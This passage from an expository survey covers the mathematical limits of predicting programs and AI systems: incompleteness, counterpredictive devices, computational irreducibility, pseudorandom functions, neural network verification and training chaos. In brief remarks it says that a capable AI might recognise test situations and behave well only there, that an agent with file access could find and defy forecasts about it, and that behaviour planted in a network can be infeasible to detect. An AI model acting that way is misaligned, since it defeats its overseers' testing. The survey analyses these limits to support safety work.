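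The proof uses a program that checks every possible proof in the system, shortest first, until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above *L*, and then prints that string. Suppose the rules of the system and the instructions for the search take 50,000 bits, and let *L* be 1,000,000, a number that takes 20 bits to write. If the search ever succeeded, a program of about 50,020 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. So the search never succeeds, and the system contains no such proof.

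Suppose an auditor has a two-million-bit log of an agent's decisions, and a hundred teams have failed to find a pattern in it. The statement that the log has no description shorter than itself may well be true, but the auditor can't prove it in this system. Adding axioms may raise the limit, but the stronger system also has a limit. Someone could refute the statement by finding just one shorter program that prints the log.

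The theorem does not rule out good evidence. Someone who knows that a log records fair coin tosses can be more than 99.9% confident that no program more than ten bits shorter than the log will print it. The theorem also applies to programs that may run for any length of time. With a time limit, the question becomes decidable, because a computer can run every shorter program for the permitted number of steps and compare the results with the log. This would take far too long for a long log, but a computer could actually check whether any program of up to 30 bits prints the log within a million steps.

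### Systems that do the opposite

The program *D* in the halting proof has a simple physical counterpart. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light. If someone enters the forecast that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they enter red, it flashes green. The box is easy to build and nothing in it is random, yet no forecaster who has to enter the forecast into it can be right.

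Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to two equations. Let the forecast *P* and the action *A* each be 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires *P* = *A*, but the box is built so that *A* = 1 − *P*. Together these give *P* = 1 − *P*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. More data or a faster computer would not help, because the forecaster already knows everything relevant about the box.

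The argument fails if the forecast stays hidden. Suppose the forecaster enters "green" into the box and writes "red" on a piece of paper that the box cannot read. The written forecast is correct. Rummens (2022) similarly argues in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the forecaster may have the correct answer in memory but be unable to reveal it without making it false. The equations show only that one way of announcing a forecast cannot work, not that the box is unpredictable. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) likewise argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable.

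Secrecy is not always enough, however, because someone may be able to defy a forecast without hearing it. In the version that started the debate, *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined a person who wants to prove the forecaster wrong, has all the forecaster's information and has time to work out what it implies. If it implied that the person would choose the left-hand door, they would work this out and choose the right-hand one. The information therefore either contains a falsehood or implies no particular choice. Scriven noted that a programmer could easily give a computer the same motive.

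His conditions are demanding, because a forecaster can still succeed by using data or a method that the system lacks, or by finishing a calculation that the system has no time to repeat. A company testing an AI agent would therefore need to keep both its forecasts and the means of reproducing them out of the agent's reach. An agent with access to all the company's files might find either.

Victor Gijsbers has argued that the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof, a view that Takács reports and defends in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. On this view, a system that can run the forecaster's algorithm can work out the forecast and do the opposite, so even a forecaster outside the universe would fail with that algorithm. Rummens replies that the example is technically correct but artificial, and that in other versions of the paradox nothing is undecidable. Gijsbers's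 argument provides a system that defeats any given forecasting algorithm, as Legg's did for sequences of bits, but it does not provide a single system that defeats every algorithm.

Whether a forecast can be defeated also depends on what it predicts. Scriven claimed that a contrary agent can also defeat forecasts of rates, by choosing left (100 − *r*)% of the time when the forecast is *r*%, but a forecast of 50% then comes true. In general, a public forecast can be right if publishing some number leads people to behave as it describes. Suppose that publishing a forecast of *p*% for an election candidate makes supporters complacent, so that the candidate's actual share is 80 − *p*/4. A forecast of 64% is then right, because 80 − 64/4 = 64.

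Scriven noted that this can fail if the reaction changes abruptly. If the candidate gets 45% whenever the forecast is above 50%, and 55% otherwise, every published forecast is wrong. Ismael observes that forecasts can affect elections and share prices but hardly affect the tides.

### Players who cannot learn to predict each other

In some situations, a forecaster reveals a forecast by acting on it. Economists usually assume that people choose the best action given what they expect others to do. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) proved that choosing this way can make accurate expectations impossible. In certain repeated games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other's behaviour, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

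A simple coin game shows how acting on a forecast can make it wrong. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player comes to expect heads more often than tails. If the stakes are equal, the first player's best reply is to show heads every time. The second player notices and switches to tails, so the first player's expectation is now wrong. Both can forecast accurately if they choose at random in the right proportions, but each player's right proportion depends on the other's payoffs, which that player doesn't know.

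Foster and Young show that the forecast probabilities are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds, though not necessarily all. Each player also sees only the other's past actions. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that further restrictions on the game can make prediction possible. A researcher who only watches two AI systems play, with access to their code, doesn't have to act on a forecast and so doesn't reveal it to them.

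### Must a smarter system be unpredictable?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a much shorter argument specifically about AI. He sets out to prove, in four steps, that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
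3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step is the weak point. Suppose a clerk runs an exact copy of the system, including any random numbers it uses, on a faster computer with the same inputs. The clerk can read each decision before the original makes it, without understanding any of them. If the copy counts as part of the predictor because it does the thinking, then the predictor is as smart as the superintelligence, but this does not contradict the definition, which compares the system only with people.

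The proof works better if "predict" means working out each decision by unaided human reasoning. But it then adds little to the definition, which already implies that people who reason less well than a system won't always reach its conclusions. They may still reach many of them. A beginner can predict a chess champion's move when only one move is legal. At most, the contradiction shows that no person can predict every decision, which leaves open how many they can predict.

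Yampolskiy concedes part of this. He writes that unpredictability limits how good statistical forecasts can be but still allows them to be better than chance. He also cites Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn the results of some programs is to run them. In their later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves room for imperfect forecasts that are precise enough to be useful. They ask how much predictability would be enough, which is the question a safety engineer needs to answer.

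### Predicting the moves and predicting the winner

Yampolskiy's examples include Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers did not know which move it would make on each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win.

The result of a chess game can be much easier to forecast than the moves. Suppose an expert guesses a strong chess program's next move correctly 60% of the time, and the guesses are independent. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. But someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can forecast the result from the two players' ratings. In the rating system that chess federations use, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%, counting a draw as half a point.

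As a system becomes more intelligent, an observer can grow less confident about its exact actions but more confident about their final outcome. Yampolskiy quotes a source that calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the writer Vernor Vinge. This pattern assumes that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve and that no equally strong opponent stands in its way.

Chess is also unusually safe, because the rules limit what can happen on the way to a win. Most tasks have no such rules. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable outcome, and he thinks the great majority are unsafe. A company may be able to forecast with 99% confidence that a coding agent will finish a job, and still not know whether it will delete a database in the process. The agent's skill offers little reassurance that it won't. A restriction that blocks deletions would support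 a better forecast, provided the agent cannot get around it.

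## Behaviour that no shortcut can compute

Anyone with the code, the input and enough time can predict a deterministic program by running a copy of it, so calling the program unpredictable makes sense only if the predictor's resources are limited. The claim usually means that no method can predict the program's behaviour with much less computation than running it takes.

Some programs do have shortcuts that take far fewer steps. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes about a million additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations.

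### Wolfram's hypothesis

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems have no such formula, and called them computationally irreducible. There is no faster way to learn the state of such a system after a million steps than to work through every step, as Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

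Wolfram's evidence came from cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates all of them at once at every step. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram ran them and sorted them into four classes by appearance. Rules in the first two classes settle down or form regular patterns, those in class 3 look random, and those in class 4 mix regular patterns with random-looking ones. From these experiments, he hypothesised that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

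A hypothesis about most rules does not show that any particular rule lacks a shortcut, and neither does a random appearance. Rule 90, which replaces every cell with the XOR of its two neighbours, belongs to class 3 and produces random-looking patterns from a random starting row, but it has a shortcut. After one step, a cell's left neighbour holds the XOR of the starting values of the cell itself and the cell two places to its left. The right neighbour holds the XOR of the starting values of the cell itself and the cell two places to its right. The second step XORs these two results, and the cell's own starting value cancels out because it occurs twice. Two steps therefore give the XOR of the cells two places away on either side. By the same argument, four steps give the XOR of the cells four places away, and the pattern continues for every power of two. After 2²⁰ steps, just over a million,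 every cell is the XOR of only two cells in the starting row.

Wolfram's idea is also too strong if taken literally, because even a rule with no formula allows small speedups. A programmer can precompute what every possible block of 18 cells does to its middle six cells over six steps. The table has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 entries, and each lookup replaces at least 36 updates. A precise claim of irreducibility therefore has to specify how large a speedup it rules out.

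### What computer scientists have proved

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time, a result known as the time hierarchy theorem. For example, there is a yes-or-no question that some program answers in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the input, but that no program can always answer within *n*² steps.

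The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument about halting. A program *D* receives an input of length *n*, made up of the text of a program *p* followed by any amount of padding. *D* runs *p* on this whole input for up to about *n*³ steps and, if *p* has finished by then, gives the opposite answer. If *q* is any program that always finishes within *n*² steps, then with enough padding after the text of *q*, *D* has time to run *q* to the end and contradict it. So no program that always finishes within *n*² steps gives the same answer as *D* on every input.

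This theorem depends on no unproved assumption, and it rules out a general shortcut. If a forecaster could work out any program's output after *t* steps in about √*t* steps, it could give *D*'s answers in about *n*¹·⁵ steps, which the theorem shows is impossible. But *D* is an artificial program, built only to contradict faster ones. The theorem leaves open whether a particular program that someone cares about has a shortcut, as Rule 90 does.

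The best-known result about a particular simple rule is Cook's proof that Rule 110 can imitate any computer program if the starting row encodes that program. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes the rule in two clauses: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells keep their values. A row with a single 1 grows to the left as 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that Rule 110 can imitate programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number the original program takes.

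*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) concludes from this that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Predicting one cell *t* steps ahead is in P because the cell depends on 2*t* + 1 starting cells, and simulating forward from them takes *t*² updates. "Complete" means that every other problem in P can be translated into a question about Rule 110, so none of them is harder.

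The result matters mainly for parallel computers. With a processor for every cell, simulating a million steps takes a million rounds instead of a trillion updates. A parallel computer of reasonable size can solve some problems in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of *t*, which might be a few hundred when *t* is a million. These problems form the class NC. If predicting Rule 110 were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most researchers think that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it, so the proof that Rule 110 is unpredictable in this sense depends on that assumption.

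Smaller savings remain possible. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs P-complete automata that imitate another machine slowly, for example by taking *n*² steps to reproduce *n* steps of the machine. If the starting row encodes such a run, a forecaster can run the machine directly, so a thousand steps can replace a million. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), which applies these ideas to machine learning, infers from the results on Rule 110 that computing a cell requires simulating each step in sequence "without shortcuts". The theorem does not establish a claim that strong. Israeli and Goldenfeld likewise treat Rule 110 as proven irreducible because it can imitate any program, but this claim is true only if "irreducible" allows for a polynomial saving.

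Mathematicians also have to prove hardness one rule at a time. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a rule under which cells follow the local majority and never change back. A parallel computer can predict the rule quickly on a line, but predicting a two-dimensional version is P-complete.

### Giving up detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether forecasts become easier if the forecaster gives up some detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of *N*, kept only part of the information about each block, and looked for a new rule that governed what remained. Running the original automaton for *N* steps and then discarding the detail had to give exactly the same result as discarding the detail first and running the new rule for one step. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

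Rule 146, for example, produces complicated, random-looking patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether all three were 1. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a block is all 1s only if it and both its neighbours were all 1s at the previous step. A run of ten all-1 blocks therefore shrinks to eight, then six, and disappears after five block steps, or 15 steps of the original automaton. A forecaster can work this out without simulating any cells. However, nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

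For Rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a much simpler forecast, which is that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. This follows from the rule, under which a cell becomes 0 only if it and its neighbours were 000, 100 or 111. If the middle cell of 01010 came from 000 or 100, the cell to its right could become 1 only if the next cell along was 1, but then that next cell would also become 1, and the pattern requires a 0 there. If the middle cell came from 111, a similar contradiction arises on the left. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the resulting dynamics trivial, which is true from a physicist's point of view, but a safety engineer would be glad to have a proof that a dangerous pattern never appears, however complicated everything else is.

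They also describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, so the full automaton is as hard to predict as Rule 110, but the digits alone are easy to predict. Similarly, the wording of the refund agent with a payment cap may be very hard to predict, but its largest payment is not.

The search failed for sixteen rules, including Rule 30, whose output looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld do not know whether it failed because they had too little computing power or for some deeper reason.

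### Seeing only the replies

These results all assume that the forecaster knows the rule. Often an outsider sees only inputs and outputs, which is called black-box access. In 1950 Turing gave an early example, a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its reply to an untried number.

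Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because nobody has found complete laws of their behaviour. His program followed complete laws, and he thought even a thousand years of observation would not reveal them. At two seconds per reply, an observer could test about 16 billion of the 10¹⁶ possible inputs in that time, or fewer than two in a million.

The replies from Turing's program probably contained enough information to identify it. Suppose each of its 1,000 units of storage held 40 bits, so that there are at most 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidate programs of that size. If a wrong candidate has only a one in 10¹⁶ chance of matching any given reply, about 760 replies would eliminate almost all the wrong candidates. The obstacle is the computation needed to search through them. Turing posed the problem as a challenge and did not prove that there was no faster method.

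In the 1980s the cryptographers Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali turned this kind of challenge into a definition and showed how to meet it. A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. An outsider without the key may choose inputs, see the replies and use them to choose more inputs. By definition, no outsider with a feasible amount of computing can distinguish the replies from coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage. Predicting new replies is therefore infeasible too, because nobody can predict coin tosses, so successful predictions would distinguish the replies from them.

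The construction starts with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a string twice as long, which no feasible test can distinguish from a random one. The secret key is a short random string. To compute the function for the input 011, the key-holder applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result, because the first bit is 0. The key-holder then applies the generator to that half and keeps the right half, because the second bit is 1. The third bit is also 1, so the key-holder applies the generator once more and keeps the right half again, which is the function's output. An input of 128 bits needs only 128 applications of the generator, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

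To prove that this is secure, we replace the generator's outputs with truly random strings, a few at a time, until the outsider sees only random replies. If the outsider could tell the original function from a random one, at least one replacement would make a noticeable difference. The outsider's method could then be used to tell the generator's output from a random string, which we assume is infeasible. So the proof holds only if a secure generator exists.

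Suppose the online shop uses a pseudorandom function of the order number to decide which half of all refund requests go to a human checker. A fraudster has seen a million past decisions.

| Forecast | Shop, with the key | Fraudster, without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a new order number goes to the checker | Always right | Right about half the time |
| How many of 10,000 new order numbers go to the checker | Exact | Between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95 times in 100 |
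| Whether an order number seen before will go to the checker again | Always right | Always right |

If the key has 128 bits, slightly more than 128 past decisions would usually be enough to identify it, since each decision rules out about half of the remaining keys. But the fraudster would still have to find the right key among 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

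The irreducible error is therefore practically zero for someone who has seen those past decisions, but every feasible predictor does about as badly as a coin toss. An analyst who saw only the failed forecasts would probably conclude that the decisions were random.

### Simple functions that nobody can learn

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that the same problem can affect much simpler functions. They considered a learner that receives random examples, each with the correct answer, and must produce a predictor for new cases. The predictor can take any form, as long as it and the learner run in polynomial time.

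Public-key ciphers allow anyone to encrypt a message but only the key-holder to decrypt it. Anyone can therefore make training examples for decryption by encrypting random bits and recording each one with its encrypted form. A learner that could generalise from these examples could decrypt new messages, which would break the cipher. If the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can predict the encrypted bit even slightly better than guessing.

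Kearns and Valiant then showed that very simple devices can do the decryption if the input includes some numbers calculated in advance. These devices include short logical formulas, machines with a modest number of internal states, and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are a type of neural network. The result covers every efficient learning method, whereas a theorem about perceptrons doesn't apply to networks with an added layer. It depends on the security of ciphers such as RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break.

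The result also depends on whether the learner can choose inputs. Dana Angluin had shown in 1987 that a learner who can do this, and who also receives random examples, can efficiently learn the machines with internal states. Even a learner who chooses inputs cannot efficiently learn pseudorandom functions, but computing those functions takes more elaborate programs.

None of this shows that a network trained on ordinary data behaves like a cipher. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the network learned its behaviour from examples. That is evidence that an efficient procedure can learn most of this behaviour, and another learner given the same examples could probably do much the same. Quirks that come from the network's random starting weights may be harder to reproduce.

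Anyone who proved such a result without assuming that a cipher is secure would also have to prove that P differs from NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. If P equals NP, a computer can also answer all these problems quickly.

If P equals NP, the fraudster could quickly find out whether any key beginning with 0 fits all the past decisions. This question is in NP because anyone can quickly test a proposed key against the record. The answer would give the fraudster a possible first bit, and repeating this for each later bit would produce a complete key after 128 questions. With enough past decisions, any key that fits them all will also predict nearly all new ones.

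The same method would work against any family of functions that are quick to compute from a short key. Proving that no efficient predictor works against one such family would therefore prove that P differs from NP. The converse does not follow, because even if P differs from NP, hard cases might be rare, and a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find.

### Checking a network from the inside

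Some limits on black-box testing need no assumption about computing, because the system's replies lack the necessary information. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tester who sees only outputs may have to try a number of inputs proportional to the total number possible to prove that a system never misbehaves, since it could misbehave only on the last input. A language model has far too many possible prompts for anyone to try them all.

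An auditor with the network's weights can reason about many inputs at once, which is the aim of neural network verification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines verification as proving that a network's output has some property for every input in a stated set. A typical property is that a classifier keeps the same label for a photograph as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

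In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that violates the property is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a fast method for one would prove that P equals NP.

The proof shows that a small network can represent a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle requires at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* to be true, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) equals 1 if the requirement holds and 0 otherwise. A network can compute one such expression for each requirement and add the results, while another part of it enforces inputs of 0 or 1. With 50 requirements, the output reaches 50 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach 50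 could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

This is a worst-case result. Katz and colleagues also built a verifier, Reluplex, and used it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs 0, so a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states, but the verifier could rule out most of them without examining each one.

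Verifiers today save time by calculating limits on each unit's value. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which these limits are too loose. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let one unit compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ and another *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each result lies between −2 and 2. A third unit adds the two results, and a verifier that uses only their separate ranges calculates that the sum lies between −4 and 4. But *x*₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2*x*₁ and never exceeds 2. The verifier's limits are correct, but they cannot prove that the sum stays below 3.

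Better methods track how each unit depends on the original inputs. If the limits are still too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases, such as one in which a given ReLU passes its input on and one in which it outputs 0. The number of cases can grow exponentially. An incomplete verifier does not split the problem and sometimes returns "unknown". According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete.

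Neural network verification has progressed considerably since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on a main set of 3,373 problems. The winning tool settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place tool, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters.

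The 94% applies to problems that researchers proposed and the competing teams voted to include, so it is not an estimate for networks in general. Many of the problems concern small changes to a single image. Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem. They also had to revise their rules for checking counterexamples, because the properties refer to exact numbers while computers round them. As a result, a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

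Proofs about language models cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention, the operation that determines how much each word draws on others, in single early layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour at GPT-2's scale, closing an open quotation mark. The proof applies to a specially constructed component, not to the model's original mechanism. It holds only for a stated set of prompts, and a counterexample exists outside that set.

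### Estimating without a proof

A developer might be content with a reliable estimate of how often a system misbehaves. Developers usually get one by running the system on a sample of inputs, but a sample is likely to miss rare events. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group that studies AI safety, is trying to calculate such estimates from a network's weights instead. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives a second reason for this approach, which is that a highly intelligent system might recognise test situations and behave well in them.

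A single ReLU shows how calculation can be more accurate than sampling. If its input has a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the calculation to networks with many layers and random weights. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and work out approximately how each layer transforms it, without running the network on any input. For every layer they track the averages, how pairs of units vary together, and some measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The average at the last layer is their estimate of the network's expected output.

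With 256 units per layer and the same amount of computing, their best methods had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling if the network is wide enough, but the proof covers only certain smooth units, not ReLUs.

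The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. The method estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, with an error below 30%, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples require. Sampling with the same compute would miss such an event 99 times out of 100.

These are estimates without guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls them heuristic because they rest on assumptions that may lack rigorous justification. The usual assumption is that quantities are independent unless someone has found a reason why they are not. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 do, a sampler would estimate 52% for the whole range. ARC's estimator starts from 50% and treats the remaining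 numbers as unaffected by those already checked, so its estimate stays very close to 50%. ARC applies the same principle to networks and never assumes that the behaviour it has examined is representative of the rest.

ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator of this kind that is at least as good as sampling, on average over random networks. Wu and colleagues go further and suggest that such methods could match any way of estimating a network's behaviour, given a record of how it was trained. They admit that this is bold. It would mean, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

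The evidence so far comes almost entirely from random networks, whereas the networks people use are trained. ARC acknowledges that trained networks are difficult even when they are tiny. It organised a public contest to improve the methods for random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final round used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and closed to entries on 17 October 2026.

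Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be provably infeasible to detect behaviour that someone has planted in a network, even with full access to the finished weights. ARC therefore wants to monitor training, record each new structure as it forms in the weights, and use that record to improve its estimates. ARC does not yet have a non-trivial example of this that it fully understands.

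## Sensitivity and randomness in training and use

An exact copy of a deterministic system predicts it perfectly, but a copy that starts from a slightly different state may soon do something else. Mathematicians usually call a system chaotic if it stays within bounds while small differences like this grow exponentially. If two runs start a tiny distance *d*₀ apart, their distance after *t* steps is roughly

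*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ *e*^(*λt*).

The number *λ* is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth per step in the logarithm of the distance:

*λ* = lim (*t* → ∞) lim (*d*₀ → 0) (1/*t*) ln(*d*(*t*)/*d*₀).

If *λ* is negative, the runs converge. If it is positive and the forecaster can tolerate an error of at most Δ, the forecast fails at the time *T* when *d*₀ *e*^(*λT*) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

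*T* = ln(Δ/*d*₀)/*λ*.

Suppose the exponent is 0.1 per step, the initial error is one part in 100 million, and the tolerance is 1. The horizon is then ln(10⁸)/0.1, or about 184 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 steps. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) uses a related measure, the Lyapunov time, which is how long a tiny distance takes to double, or about seven steps in this example.

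One of the simplest chaotic systems is an infinite string of binary digits that moves one place to the left at each step. Forecasting the first digit after 60 steps requires knowing the 61st digit of the starting string, so someone who measured only the first 50 digits can't do it. But if the starting string is random, they can forecast without any measurement that about half of the next 10,000 digits will be 1s.

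### Unpredictable from an exact start

Better measurement lets us predict an ordinary chaotic system slightly further ahead. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) proved that for some systems even perfect measurement is not enough to predict long-term behavior. He added one operation to the moving string. Before each move, the system reads a few digits around a marked position, and a fixed table determines which digits replace them and whether the string moves left or right.

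A Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's halting proof, works in much the same way, by reading a symbol, replacing it and moving along a tape. Moore's systems can therefore carry out any computation, and whether one will ever reach a certain region is undecidable because the question amounts to whether a program will halt. Moore also showed that a single particle bouncing between curved mirrors, the idealised pinball machine described by Quanta Magazine, could carry out any computation.

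Sensitivity does not cause this unpredictability, because nearby starting points in these systems typically separate more slowly than exponentially. Long-run averages are also unpredictable, since no algorithm can compute them in general. Moore's theorem concerns specially constructed systems, which he calls "somewhat contrived". They need unlimited precision, because the digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory. A neural network stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

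### Training the same network twice

Training a network starts with random weights and repeats one operation many times to adjust them. Developers first choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. If the learning rate is too large, the error can grow without limit and training fails.

*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps the boundary between training settings that work and those that fail. Sohl-Dickstein used a tiny network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and a separate learning rate for each of its two layers of weights. He trained it at every point on a fine grid of learning rates, usually for 500 steps, with the same starting weights and data each time. As he zoomed in on the boundary, doubling the magnification about 50 times, new detail kept appearing over more than ten powers of ten,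 which makes the boundary a fractal. Five variations of the experiment gave the same result, including one that trained on random subsets of the data.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) found similar boundaries in transformers, the type of network behind language models. It gives the fractal dimensions in Sohl-Dickstein's experiments as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a filled area has dimension 2. The dimension *D* determines how much extra precision helps. If someone knows the learning rates only to within *ε*, the outcome is uncertain in every square of side *ε* that touches the boundary. The number of these squares grows as *ε*^(−*D*) and each has area *ε*², so the uncertain area is proportional to *ε*^(2−*D*). Knowing the learning rates a thousand times more precisely shrinks this area by a factor of 1,000 for a smooth boundary and about 300 for a dimension of 1.17.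 For a dimension of 1.98, it shrinks by only 13%.

These results are measurements, not theorems, and they concern only the boundary. Far from it, it is easy to forecast whether training will work. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions to examine by hand, and he says some parts of the boundary are not fractal. He also notes that the best settings are typically near the edge of instability, so developers can't simply avoid the area. The effect does not require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal boundaries by adding a cosine ripple to a simple error function.

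Successful training runs can also produce different networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. They removed all randomness from training, copied a network at some point during training, changed the copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a different final network. To check that the difference mattered, they mixed the weights of the two networks in various proportions. The mixtures had a higher error than the originals, so the two runs had reached separate low-error regions.

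The same change had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Making the network wider and shallower and raising the learning rate more gradually also reduced the early sensitivity, but did not remove it. The distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially, so the horizon formula does not apply here, despite the paper's title. Average accuracy on new images was between 88% and 90% in all the CIFAR-10 settings tested.

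Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much results vary between training runs by training the same kind of classifier 60,000 times with different random choices. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points. Results on single images were much less predictable. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Both were classified correctly in 21.8% of runs, close to the 22.0% expected if the two errors were independent.

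Independence explains why the average is so steady. If a run gets image *i* wrong with probability *pᵢ*, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of the error rate on *n* images is

(1/*n*²) Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

For the 10,000 test images, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. This small spread is mostly luck with the particular test images. The best quarter of runs on one half of the images averaged only 0.02 points better than the remaining runs on the other half.

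Jordan also found exceptions. After only four passes through the training data, accuracy varied by 0.56 points across runs. Runs also differed in real quality when he adapted BERT-large, a language model, to a new task, and when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Consistent average accuracy on familiar data therefore does not guarantee that two training runs will behave alike in unfamiliar situations, which are often the ones that worry safety engineers.

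### Systems that learn from each other

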